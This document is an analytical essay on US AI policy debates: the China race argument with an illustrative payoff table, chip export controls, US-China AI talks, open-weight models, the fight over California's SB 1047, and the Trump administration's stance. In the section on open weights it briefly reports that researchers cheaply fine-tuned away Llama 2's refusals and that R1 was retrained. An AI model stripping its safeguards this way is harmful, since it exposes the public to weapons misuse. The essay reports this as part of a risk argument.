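American officials have begun to treat the models themselves as dangerous to share. On 12 June 2026 the government placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, which it later removed. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, this was the first time the government had controlled a frontier model rather than the chips that models run on.

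### When does it pay to race?

The fourth step compares two bad outcomes, which requires some idea of how likely each one is. A simple game shows why. The United States and China each choose whether to limit AI development or race. A country that races alone takes the lead and scores 10, while the other scores −10. If both make the same choice, neither gains on the other. A catastrophe lowers each country's score by 1,000. It can happen only if at least one country races, and it is equally likely whether one or both do.

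All these numbers are invented, and the last assumption favours the investors because it means American restraint does not improve safety if China continues. The table gives the average American score for three levels of risk. China's scores are the same with the two countries' choices swapped.

| United States | China | No risk of catastrophe | 0.5% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
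| Races | Limits | 10 | 5 | −40 |
| Limits | Races | −10 | −15 | −60 |
| Races | Races | 0 | −5 | −50 |

With no risk of catastrophe, the United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the investors are right.

At 0.5%, racing is still the better choice whether China limits AI (5 versus 0) or races (−5 versus −15). But if both countries reason this way, each ends up with −5, when each could have had 0 if both had limited AI. Both would gain from an agreement to limit AI, as long as each could catch the other cheating and respond.

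At 5% the right choice depends on China. If China limits, the United States should limit too, since 0 is far better than −40. If China races, the United States should still race, since −50 is slightly better than −60. American officials may not know which China is doing, but they don't need to be certain. Write p for the risk of catastrophe and v for the probability that China keeps to its limits. Limiting is the better choice when

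v > 0.01 / p

At a 5% risk, the officials need to be just over 20% confident that China is keeping its word. At 2% they need to be just over 50% confident, and below 1% no amount of confidence is enough.

The answer depends on the scores and risks assumed. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be terrible might value the lead at 100 instead of 10, and then racing scores higher even if it carries a 5% risk and China limits itself. But a second racing country may add to the danger. If one country racing creates a 3% risk and two create a 5% risk, the United States scores −40 if it holds back while China races and −50 if it races too, so it should hold back.

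The China argument can't replace a judgment of the risk of AI catastrophe. An investor who says that America must race is assuming that catastrophe is unlikely, that losing to China would be nearly as bad, or that nobody could trust China to keep an agreement. Sacks came closest to weighing the two risks against each other in May 2025, when he called existential risk much less likely than a Chinese victory. But he needed to compare how much a slowdown would change each risk, and how bad each outcome would be.

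Verification would be difficult but perhaps possible. Developing a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips, as a speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing explained, and companies put them in huge buildings that inspectors could visit. Andreessen's objection that a government would have to monitor every computer is much stronger for small models than for frontier ones. A new training method would be harder for inspectors to detect. Reagan, whose slogan Andreessen borrowed, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that let each country's inspectors visit the other's missile sites.

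### DeepSeek and the size of the lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that scored close to OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for the model R1 was built on had cost under $6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and the price of the chips. Alarmed investors sold Nvidia shares, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

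Andreessen called the release America's "Sputnik moment", according to Semafor. His partner Anjney Midha took it as a message from Chinese developers that they would not slow down even if the West did. Sacks said people had thought Chinese models were years behind and now realised they were "only months behind", according to Tom's Hardware (*White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*).

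DeepSeek's success is strong evidence that a Chinese company can catch up quickly. It is weaker evidence for the second step of the argument, that China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips, and it released R1 four months after OpenAI showed that this kind of model worked. A company that follows a leader will probably slow down somewhat when the leader does.

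In a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen said people could argue about how much of China's progress was invention and how much was "fast follow". He also said it was very easy to steal a company's software, for instance by paying a cleaner to plug a memory stick into a machine. If theft is that easy, faster American work also gives China more to steal. He expected "primarily a bipolar world for quite a while", which falls far short of Western dominance inside China.

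Sacks's estimates of the American lead have varied. While he was at the White House, he said China was only three to six months behind, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. The Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* later attributed to him an estimate of about six months. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that by June he put the lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation.

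These are one man's rough statements, but they fit the best-known measurement. Epoch AI, a research group, compared models' scores on many tests and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. Such comparisons leave out unreleased models and don't settle whether the gap is now growing or shrinking. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Marcus wrote that China was closing the gap, but not because America had too much regulation.

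The size of the lead matters for the third step. If the lead is seven months and a law delays each American model by three months for testing, the United States would still be four months ahead even if China didn't slow at all. If the lead is only three months, the same law would eliminate it. But many of the rules that the investors opposed would have caused much shorter delays, and a disclosure law like SB 53 should cause very little delay, so the race argument is far stronger against a long pause than against a reporting rule.

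China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has made companies assess and register many chatbots before offering them to the public, and DeepSeek caught up under those rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States could likewise regulate AI better at home without stifling competition.

### Why sell chips to the rival?

If the first country to build very powerful AI wins a decisive advantage, America shouldn't sell its rival the hardware to build it. The Biden administration reasoned this way and tried to keep the most advanced chips out of China. Sacks thought the administration had gone too far.

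In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, after blocking them earlier in the year. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, said the United States was not selling "the latest and greatest" and could deprive the Chinese technology company Huawei of part of the market, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* that Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip".

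At an event that September, reported in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan said that winning the AI race meant getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share". Amodei objected there that even older chips would help China improve its models. Krishnan answered that each sale took revenue from companies like Huawei and so slowed their progress.

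Krishnan's argument is reasonable. A chip sold to a Chinese laboratory helps it today, but the sale also takes revenue from Huawei, which may leave Huawei with worse chips in five years. Whether the sales are wise depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. If that happens within two or three years, Huawei's chips in 2030 hardly matter, and selling to China is a mistake. If the race is a long commercial contest, the sales make more sense, but a few months of safety testing are then unlikely to decide the race. It is therefore difficult to defend both the chip sales and the claim that America can't spare the time for tests.

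A larger market share for Huawei is also not the disaster that the fourth step describes. Countries often lose markets to each other, and a government that would accept some risk of extinction to prevent an authoritarian world might not accept it to sell more chips.

China was also reluctant to buy American chips. That September, Beijing told its big technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. Sacks took this as a reason to loosen the controls, writing on X that "China is not desperate for our chips", according to a report carried by Webull. In December, with Sacks's support, Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. Within the week Sacks admitted "They're rejecting our chips" and suggested that China wanted semiconductor independence, in an interview quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025). But if China is determined to build up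 Huawei anyway, American sales can't do much to hold Huawei back.

Some of the strongest critics of the sales take the race as seriously as Sacks does. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate in June 2026 that export controls were essential to keeping America's advantages (*AI and the American Dream*). The same month, Bresnick (2026) warned in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that the administration, alarmed by China's controls on rare earths, might be giving up a long-term lead for short-term stability. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra defended chip controls in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, saying that hardware would be America's advantage for the next several years. Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, just as Nvidia gains by selling chips.

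### Talks with Beijing

When Amodei and Altman called for slower frontier development in September 2026, Sacks wrote, "Go ahead," according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He told the two companies that they were setting the pace and could slow down without waiting for regulation. He added that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement".

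But a voluntary slowdown would reduce America's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Sacks could reply that a company can end a voluntary pause as soon as China gets close, whereas Congress may take years to repeal a law. That is a fair point about how to design a law, but it also implies that America can slow down somewhat without losing its lead, and that his remaining objection is to who makes the decision.

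Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

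Trump and Xi did not agree to any limits. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, while Xi wanted AI development to stay "always under human control". Xi's statement didn't commit him to anything, but he has a reason to mean it. Andreessen told Rogan that the Chinese leadership's first priority is always to keep its population under control, and a government with that priority has good cause to fear a machine it can't control.

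Sacks had doubted that China would join a global agreement, not that it would talk, so the summit doesn't refute him. No response to the dialogue from Sacks, Andreessen or Horowitz has been found. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

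Even this modest channel would require some regulation. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a shared threshold for warning each other. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in November he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Three months earlier, Sacks had dismissed an agency for such testing as a "DMV for AI".

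## What does the open-source argument claim, and how did it fare in the fight over California's SB 1047?

Testing before release matters most for an open-weight model, because its developer can't take it back. The investors have mostly wanted to protect the freedom to publish such models. Horowitz, Paul Graham of Y Combinator and Reid Hoffman signed a statement that Meta (2023) published that July in support of open AI models. A year later, the California legislature took up the issue in the fight over Senate Bill 1047.

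### What open weights are good for

A start-up that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to spend a fortune training its own, and no supplier can raise the price or cut off access. On 24 July 2026 a16z, Y Combinator and 23 other organisations made this case in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that companies should use cheap, specialised models for everyday tasks and save frontier models for the hardest problems. Andreessen fears the alternative, which he called "an OPEC of AI" in Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024).

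The economics are sound, but the dispute is not simply between small companies and large ones. In *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*, a16z's chief legal officer, Ramaswamy, cast the big companies as the attackers. Yet Microsoft and Meta signed the 2026 letter, and Amazon had joined them in the version Microsoft (2026) posted in August. Cloud companies can earn money by running open models for customers, and Nvidia sells the chips they run on. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

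A second argument is that openness improves security. Casado told the Senate forum in December 2023 that thousands or even millions of people search open code for flaws, and so find and repair them quickly. This often works for ordinary software, because programmers can read the code and most users install the repair. A model's weights are billions of numbers that programmers can't read. They can still test how the model behaves, but if they find a dangerous flaw, a corrected version won't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

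The 2026 signatories added that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The argument is good for cybersecurity, where a defender can use AI to find a vulnerability and fix it the same day. It is weaker for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if AI designs it in an afternoon.

Researchers benefit most clearly from open models, because few universities can afford to train a large model and companies that sell access to closed ones rarely let outsiders examine their internal workings. Support for openness extends well beyond people with money in AI. R Street's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* has civil-society groups behind it.

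Some defenders of open models also argue that publishing model weights is free speech. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The panel reasoned that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads model weights that way, so the same reasoning may not apply to them.

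### "Orwellian" AI

In 2025 Sacks said the real danger was "Orwellian" AI, which would distort its answers and rewrite history to suit the people in power. He thought *1984* described the danger better than *The Terminator*. Casado had already warned the senators of "corporate or state revisions of history".

The fear is reasonable. If most people get their news and schooling from two or three chatbots, whoever trains those chatbots can slant what a whole country believes, and few users will notice. China already requires chatbots to respect official values. Open weights offer some protection. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but within about a month of its release the American company Perplexity had retrained a version to answer them.

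Unfortunately, the same kind of retraining can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon. Publishing the weights lets strangers undo a developer's decision to withhold information, whether about a massacre or about how to make a nerve agent.

The argument also applies to the government that Sacks worked for. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI that was "free from top-down ideological bias". Senator Ed Markey, in a letter to Google's chief executive, called this an unconstitutional use of federal purchasing to impose political views on chatbots (Senator Markey's office, 2025). The order covers only what the government buys, and its stated aim is neutrality. But somebody in the government has to decide which answers are neutral, and Sacks had objected to officials having that kind of influence under Biden.

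A person can hold both Sacks's fear and the fear of extinction, though he set one against the other. The two overlap, because a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. If Sacks thinks that outcome at all likely, he agrees with the people he criticises more than he appears to.

### Nobody can recall the weights

The 2026 signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to retrain the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, until it almost never refused.

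People also trick closed models into misbehaving, but the company that runs one can notice the misuse, close the account and fix the model for everyone at once.

The investors can answer that an open model adds danger only if it helps a criminal more than a textbook, a search engine or a jailbroken closed model would. In 2023 and 2024 the extra help was probably small, which is partly why the Commerce Department advised against restrictions. But it has to be assessed again for each more capable model before release.

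Developers can also make the weights safer to publish by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that this made it much harder to teach a model about biological threats afterwards, though a user could still supply the missing facts in the prompt. If the method also works in larger models, it would preserve most of what people want from open weights.

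### Had anyone opened the black box?

Casado's comparison with open code depends on whether inspectors can understand what they see. Shortly before he spoke to the senators, his firm had told President Biden that inspectors could understand it.

On 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, a16z sent him an open letter. Signatories included LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that they feared the order would stifle innovation and wanted rules that left room for open-source AI. Casado said reporting to the government would make new AI more expensive to develop, according to the Press Herald. Horowitz later called parts of the order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics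 get louder in DC* (2024). On open weights, however, the order mainly asked the Commerce Department to consult people and write a report.

In the letter, a16z also noted that safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, and claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the sentence and attributes it both to the letter and to a16z's evidence to the British Parliament. Yudkowsky and Soares are among a16z's fiercest opponents, but Casado's Senate statement confirms that the firm was making this claim. He wrote that recent advances "have now solved this problem".

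a16z sent its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords committee studying the technology. The firm seems to have adapted it hastily from the American text. It warned that Britain could fall behind China, but still told the Lords that "America's AI leadership is crucial". After the committee reported, its chair, Baroness Stowell, said the government should not take sides between open and closed models, according to Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee*.

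No research from 2023 supported the claim. In that year's most celebrated result, published in October, researchers at Anthropic broke down the activity of 512 artificial neurons into several thousand patterns that people could often interpret, such as one that responds to DNA sequences. They were studying a single-layer toy model, far too simple to hold a conversation. Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of work at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known a16z's claim was false. Casado later admitted that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. *If Anyone Builds It* found no evidence that anyone wrote to either government to correct the claim.

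Researchers have made progress since then. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of such patterns in one of its commercial models. The same year Transluce, an independent lab, investigated why a small Llama model said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The team found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly.

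They could explain one mistake this way, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and certify that it has no dangerous faults. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* cites a more recent *New York Times* article that found researchers still struggling to map even small parts of these systems.

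This weakens the claim that open models are safe because people can inspect them. It is also a reason to let more people study them. Transluce could do its work only because Meta had published the weights. Such research can often be done on a small model, so this argument for openness doesn't require companies to release their most powerful ones.

### Khosla and the Manhattan Project

In March 2024 the investors disagreed publicly over open models. Musk had just sued OpenAI, partly for abandoning its early openness. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company on X, and Andreessen replied that "Vinod is lobbying to ban open source", according to Axios' *Musk vs. moguls* (2024).

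Confino (2024) reports in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* that Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, and said AI was more serious for national security. Andreessen pretended to accept the comparison. He wrote that if AI was like the bomb, its laboratories needed armed guards, security clearances and constant surveillance, and that OpenAI had none of these. "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized," he concluded, in a post quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*. He then called the idea absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math".

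His joke makes a reasonable point, since a secret that Chinese spies can easily steal gives little protection against China. But a laboratory can improve its security, as Khosla agreed it should, whereas nobody can make published weights secret again. Even poor security keeps a model from most criminals and terrorists, who have no intelligence service to steal it. The atomic bomb also began as mathematics, so calling AI mathematics doesn't show that it is harmless.

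Neither man's position depended on AI causing extinction. Khosla said the most advanced AI should not slow down, because enemy states were an "orders of magnitude bigger danger". In CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*, he called himself a big fan of open source for everything except state-of-the-art AI.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate a few weeks before this quarrel. It covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. No model known at the time had clearly met both conditions.

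The bill would have required the developer of a covered model to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as large numbers of deaths from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules.

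Y Combinator warned in June 2024 that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener wrote back to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July, calling such claims inaccurate. a16z (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter. Legislators amended the bill later that month, so some of the letter's objections apply only to the earlier text.

| Subject | a16z's objection on 2 August | The bill that passed at the end of August |
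|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold | Even early-stage start-ups often spend over $100 million on training | More than $100 million of computing for one model, and more than 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Covered whatever it costs | Covered only at 3 × 10^25 operations or more, costing over $10 million |
| False statements | Officers must certify risks under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
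| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" is vague | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law |
| Shutdown | Applies to models the developer no longer controls | Applies only to models the developer controls |
| New regulator | A new division could change the thresholds as it liked | No new division; a state agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum |
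| Penalties | Up to 10% of the computing cost, then 30% for later violations | The same percentages, mostly for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |

a16z was right about several of these. "Reasonable assurance" was hard to interpret, and a duty to shut down copies on strangers' computers would have made open-weight releases impossible. The firm also warned that lawyers would tell developers to list every conceivable risk, which would bury the important ones. That was a better objection to the perjury clause than the threat of jail, because a person commits perjury only by swearing to something he knows is false. An honest forecast that turns out wrong doesn't qualify.

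The arguments a16z made about start-ups were much weaker. As evidence that the bill would reach them, the firm pointed out that many had raised more than $100 million. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to everything a company raises for salaries, research and several models. The firm also said that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models had been trained from scratch, so their threshold was 10^26, and Meta put the largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the three, at only 3.8 × 10^25.

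The firm then wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill's main duties fell on "developers", and someone who fine-tuned a model became one only above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so reaching the threshold would take about 21 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $42 million, far more than a start-up would have spent adapting Llama for dentists.

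a16z also compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which limited sales of "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. That is a good warning about thresholds that count only operations. SB 1047 counted dollars as well, so a model would have fallen outside it once computing became cheap enough to train it for less than $100 million.

On open models, the firm missed its best argument and wrote mostly about an advisory committee whose guidelines would not have been binding. The bigger problem was a requirement, kept in the final text, that developers take reasonable care to stop modified copies of their models from causing critical harm. Meta could not monitor everyone who had downloaded Llama the way OpenAI could monitor its customers' use of a model, so developers of very large open models would have found the bill harder to comply with. However, if open weights really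 are harder to control, a law about danger should require more of the people who publish them.

### What was the bill worth?

a16z called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because existing laws already ban biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish people afterwards, while SB 1047 was meant to stop a model from helping them in the first place. Whether that was worth the cost depends on the size and likelihood of the harm.

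Suppose the bill cost ten developers $5 million each a year, or $50 million in total. If it prevented disasters that cost $500 million each, it would have to lower the yearly chance of one by ten percentage points to justify that expense, which would be hard for any safety plan. For a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.005 percentage points would be enough. In its letter, a16z didn't estimate the bill's cost or how much it would reduce the risk.

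The firm also objected more generally that governments normally regulate software when a company sells it to consumers, not while developers are building it. This makes sense for most software, because an official can order a company to fix or withdraw a bad product. It doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

### The vote and the veto

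Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic had asked for changes in July, and after the amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Casado dismissed the amendments as window dressing, although they met several of his firm's objections.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and eight other California Democrats in Congress signed a letter against it, but large majorities in both houses of the state legislature voted for it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that it would harm academic research and open source. The Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Andreessen Horowitz* reproduces a complaint that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who opposed the bill mentioned that a16z had backed Li's company. Readers should have known about the investment, but it doesn't make her argument about academic research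 wrong.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

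In December, Casado (2024) wrote in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that advocates of "common-sense AI regulation" had breathed a sigh of relief. Yet Newsom's main reason for vetoing the bill, that it would miss dangerous small models, was almost the opposite of a16z's complaint that it would reach too many small developers.

DeepSeek soon gave his objection some support. It trained the model behind R1 using about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's threshold, at a reported computing cost of under $6 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. Wiener's supporters could answer that the first model with a dangerous new ability will probably come from a company that spends heavily, so the law would at least have covered the companies where the first warning was likely to appear.

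### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. Epoch's January 2026 estimate of a seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is also a rough guide to the lag, because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. The two later figures differ partly because the three-month average includes American open models such as Llama. The real gap may be wider, because developers can train a model to do well on public tests. None of these figures covers the closed models of autumn 2026.

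Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If open models lag by three to seven months, anyone could download a model with the same ability between April and August. The safeguards on the closed model would give governments that much time to prepare, for example by making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

A short lag between open models and those of the big laboratories helps the investors' case that open models give start-ups a real alternative. It also means investors can't dismiss the danger by saying that open models are far behind. Supporters of regulation face a different problem, because a California law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its models' weights.

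The length of the lag may depend on the closed laboratories. Nvidia's letter defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If open developers keep up partly by learning from closed models, a slowdown at the closed laboratories would slow the open ones too.

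## What did they do about AI risk once they had a part in government?

Five weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Donald Trump won the presidential election with the support of Andreessen, Horowitz and Sacks. The investors, who had been arguing with officials, now had colleagues in government, and critics could judge what they did about AI risk as well as what they said.

### Who held which post

| Name | Background in investing | Post | Dates |
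|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Founder of Craft Ventures | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then co-chair of the President's science council | Named December 2024; left the White House post in March 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | General partner at a16z | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | Named December 2024; left at the end of June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm | White House science adviser and co-chair of the science council | Confirmed March 2025 |
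| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at a16z | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Confirmed July 2025 |
| JD Vance | Co-founder of Narya Capital, which Andreessen helped to fund | Vice President | From January 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of a16z | Member of the science council | Named March 2026 |

Sacks's and Krishnan's jobs had the most to do with AI risk. Kupor's had little to do with it, because his office manages the federal workforce. Krishnan had joined a16z in 2021, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

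Sacks was a "special government employee", a part-time status that let him stay at his own firm. The law limits such employees to 130 days of work in any 12 months. He stepped down on 26 March 2026, saying he had used up his time (*White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*, The Straits Times). The arrangement drew criticism, and in November 2025 *The New York Times* counted hundreds of stakes in AI-related companies that he and his firm still held. His spokeswoman answered that he had followed the ethics rules and that public service had cost him money.

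The science council, formally the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), makes recommendations but can't issue rules. The Revolving Door Project complained in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) that only one of the council's first 13 members was a scientist.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan left to start an AI policy institution outside the government. By then influence over AI policy was passing to a wider group of officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, first among the people now in charge.

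### What the official texts say about catastrophe

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, ending the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed a replacement that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order does not mention catastrophe. It gave the President's science adviser, the national security adviser and Sacks 180 days to write an action plan.

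Vance spoke on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris, the third in a series that Britain had started in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". When a big company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He added that this did not mean dropping all concerns about safety. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

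Vance was making the regulatory capture argument, and he left open how dangerous AI is. His advice to ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the big company requesting it is sensible, but it doesn't help an official who finds that the rule would benefit both.

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July, and Sacks's podcast *All-In* co-hosted its launch event. Vance told the audience, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders," according to Fortune (2025). Sacks and Krishnan had helped to produce the plan, which expresses more concern about AI than either man usually did in public.

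America's AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It calls for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. The centre was Biden's AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and it continued to test models under the new name.

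On biology, the plan goes beyond testing. It would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer. Someone who wants to make a virus from a description needs this DNA, which specialist companies make to order. The checks would therefore make a pathogen harder to build whether the instructions came from a closed model, an open one or a library.

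The plan also says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes that the government fund a research programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on methods of controlling AI systems. Less than two years earlier, in November 2023, when Krishnan was a partner at a16z, the firm had told Biden that researchers had already resolved this black-box problem.

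Two months before the launch, Sacks had said that he saw tangible evidence only for the danger of government control. The plan he helped to write addresses the risk from weapons without requiring such evidence. He could answer that even a small risk justifies testing, because it costs little and slows nobody down. He could add that most of these provisions concern people who misuse AI, a danger that Andreessen had conceded in 2023. The section on interpretability gives a military reason, that commanders can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. That reason doesn't depend on believing that disobedient AI would kill everybody.

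Still, research on controlling AI makes sense only if AI might do things its operators don't want, and in 2023 Andreessen had called the most extreme version of that worry a category error. The plan's main weakness is that it specifies what to test for but not what the government should do when a model fails.

None of these texts gives a probability, and neither does the order on state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025. Governments can publish such estimates, as Britain did in its 2023 National Risk Register, which put the chance of a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%.

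### Overriding the states

The administration put far more effort into stopping state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of Trump's tax bill, but the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove it on 1 July. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, credit the defeat to Republican governors, influential figures in Trump's movement and child-safety groups. Few of these opponents were concerned mainly about extinction.

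That November Andreessen wrote on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", as the Revolving Door Project records. In December his allies in Congress tried to attach a similar ban to the yearly defence bill, and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order.

An executive order can't repeal state laws, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money and directed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a national law to replace the state laws. The order says the national law should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, but it doesn't list preventing a catastrophe among those aims.

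The order drew on a constitutional argument that a16z had promoted. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily even when Congress has passed no law. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case, a state law fails if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit inside the state so that people would know the melons came from Arizona. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, and the Supreme Court found the benefit to the state far too small to justify that cost.

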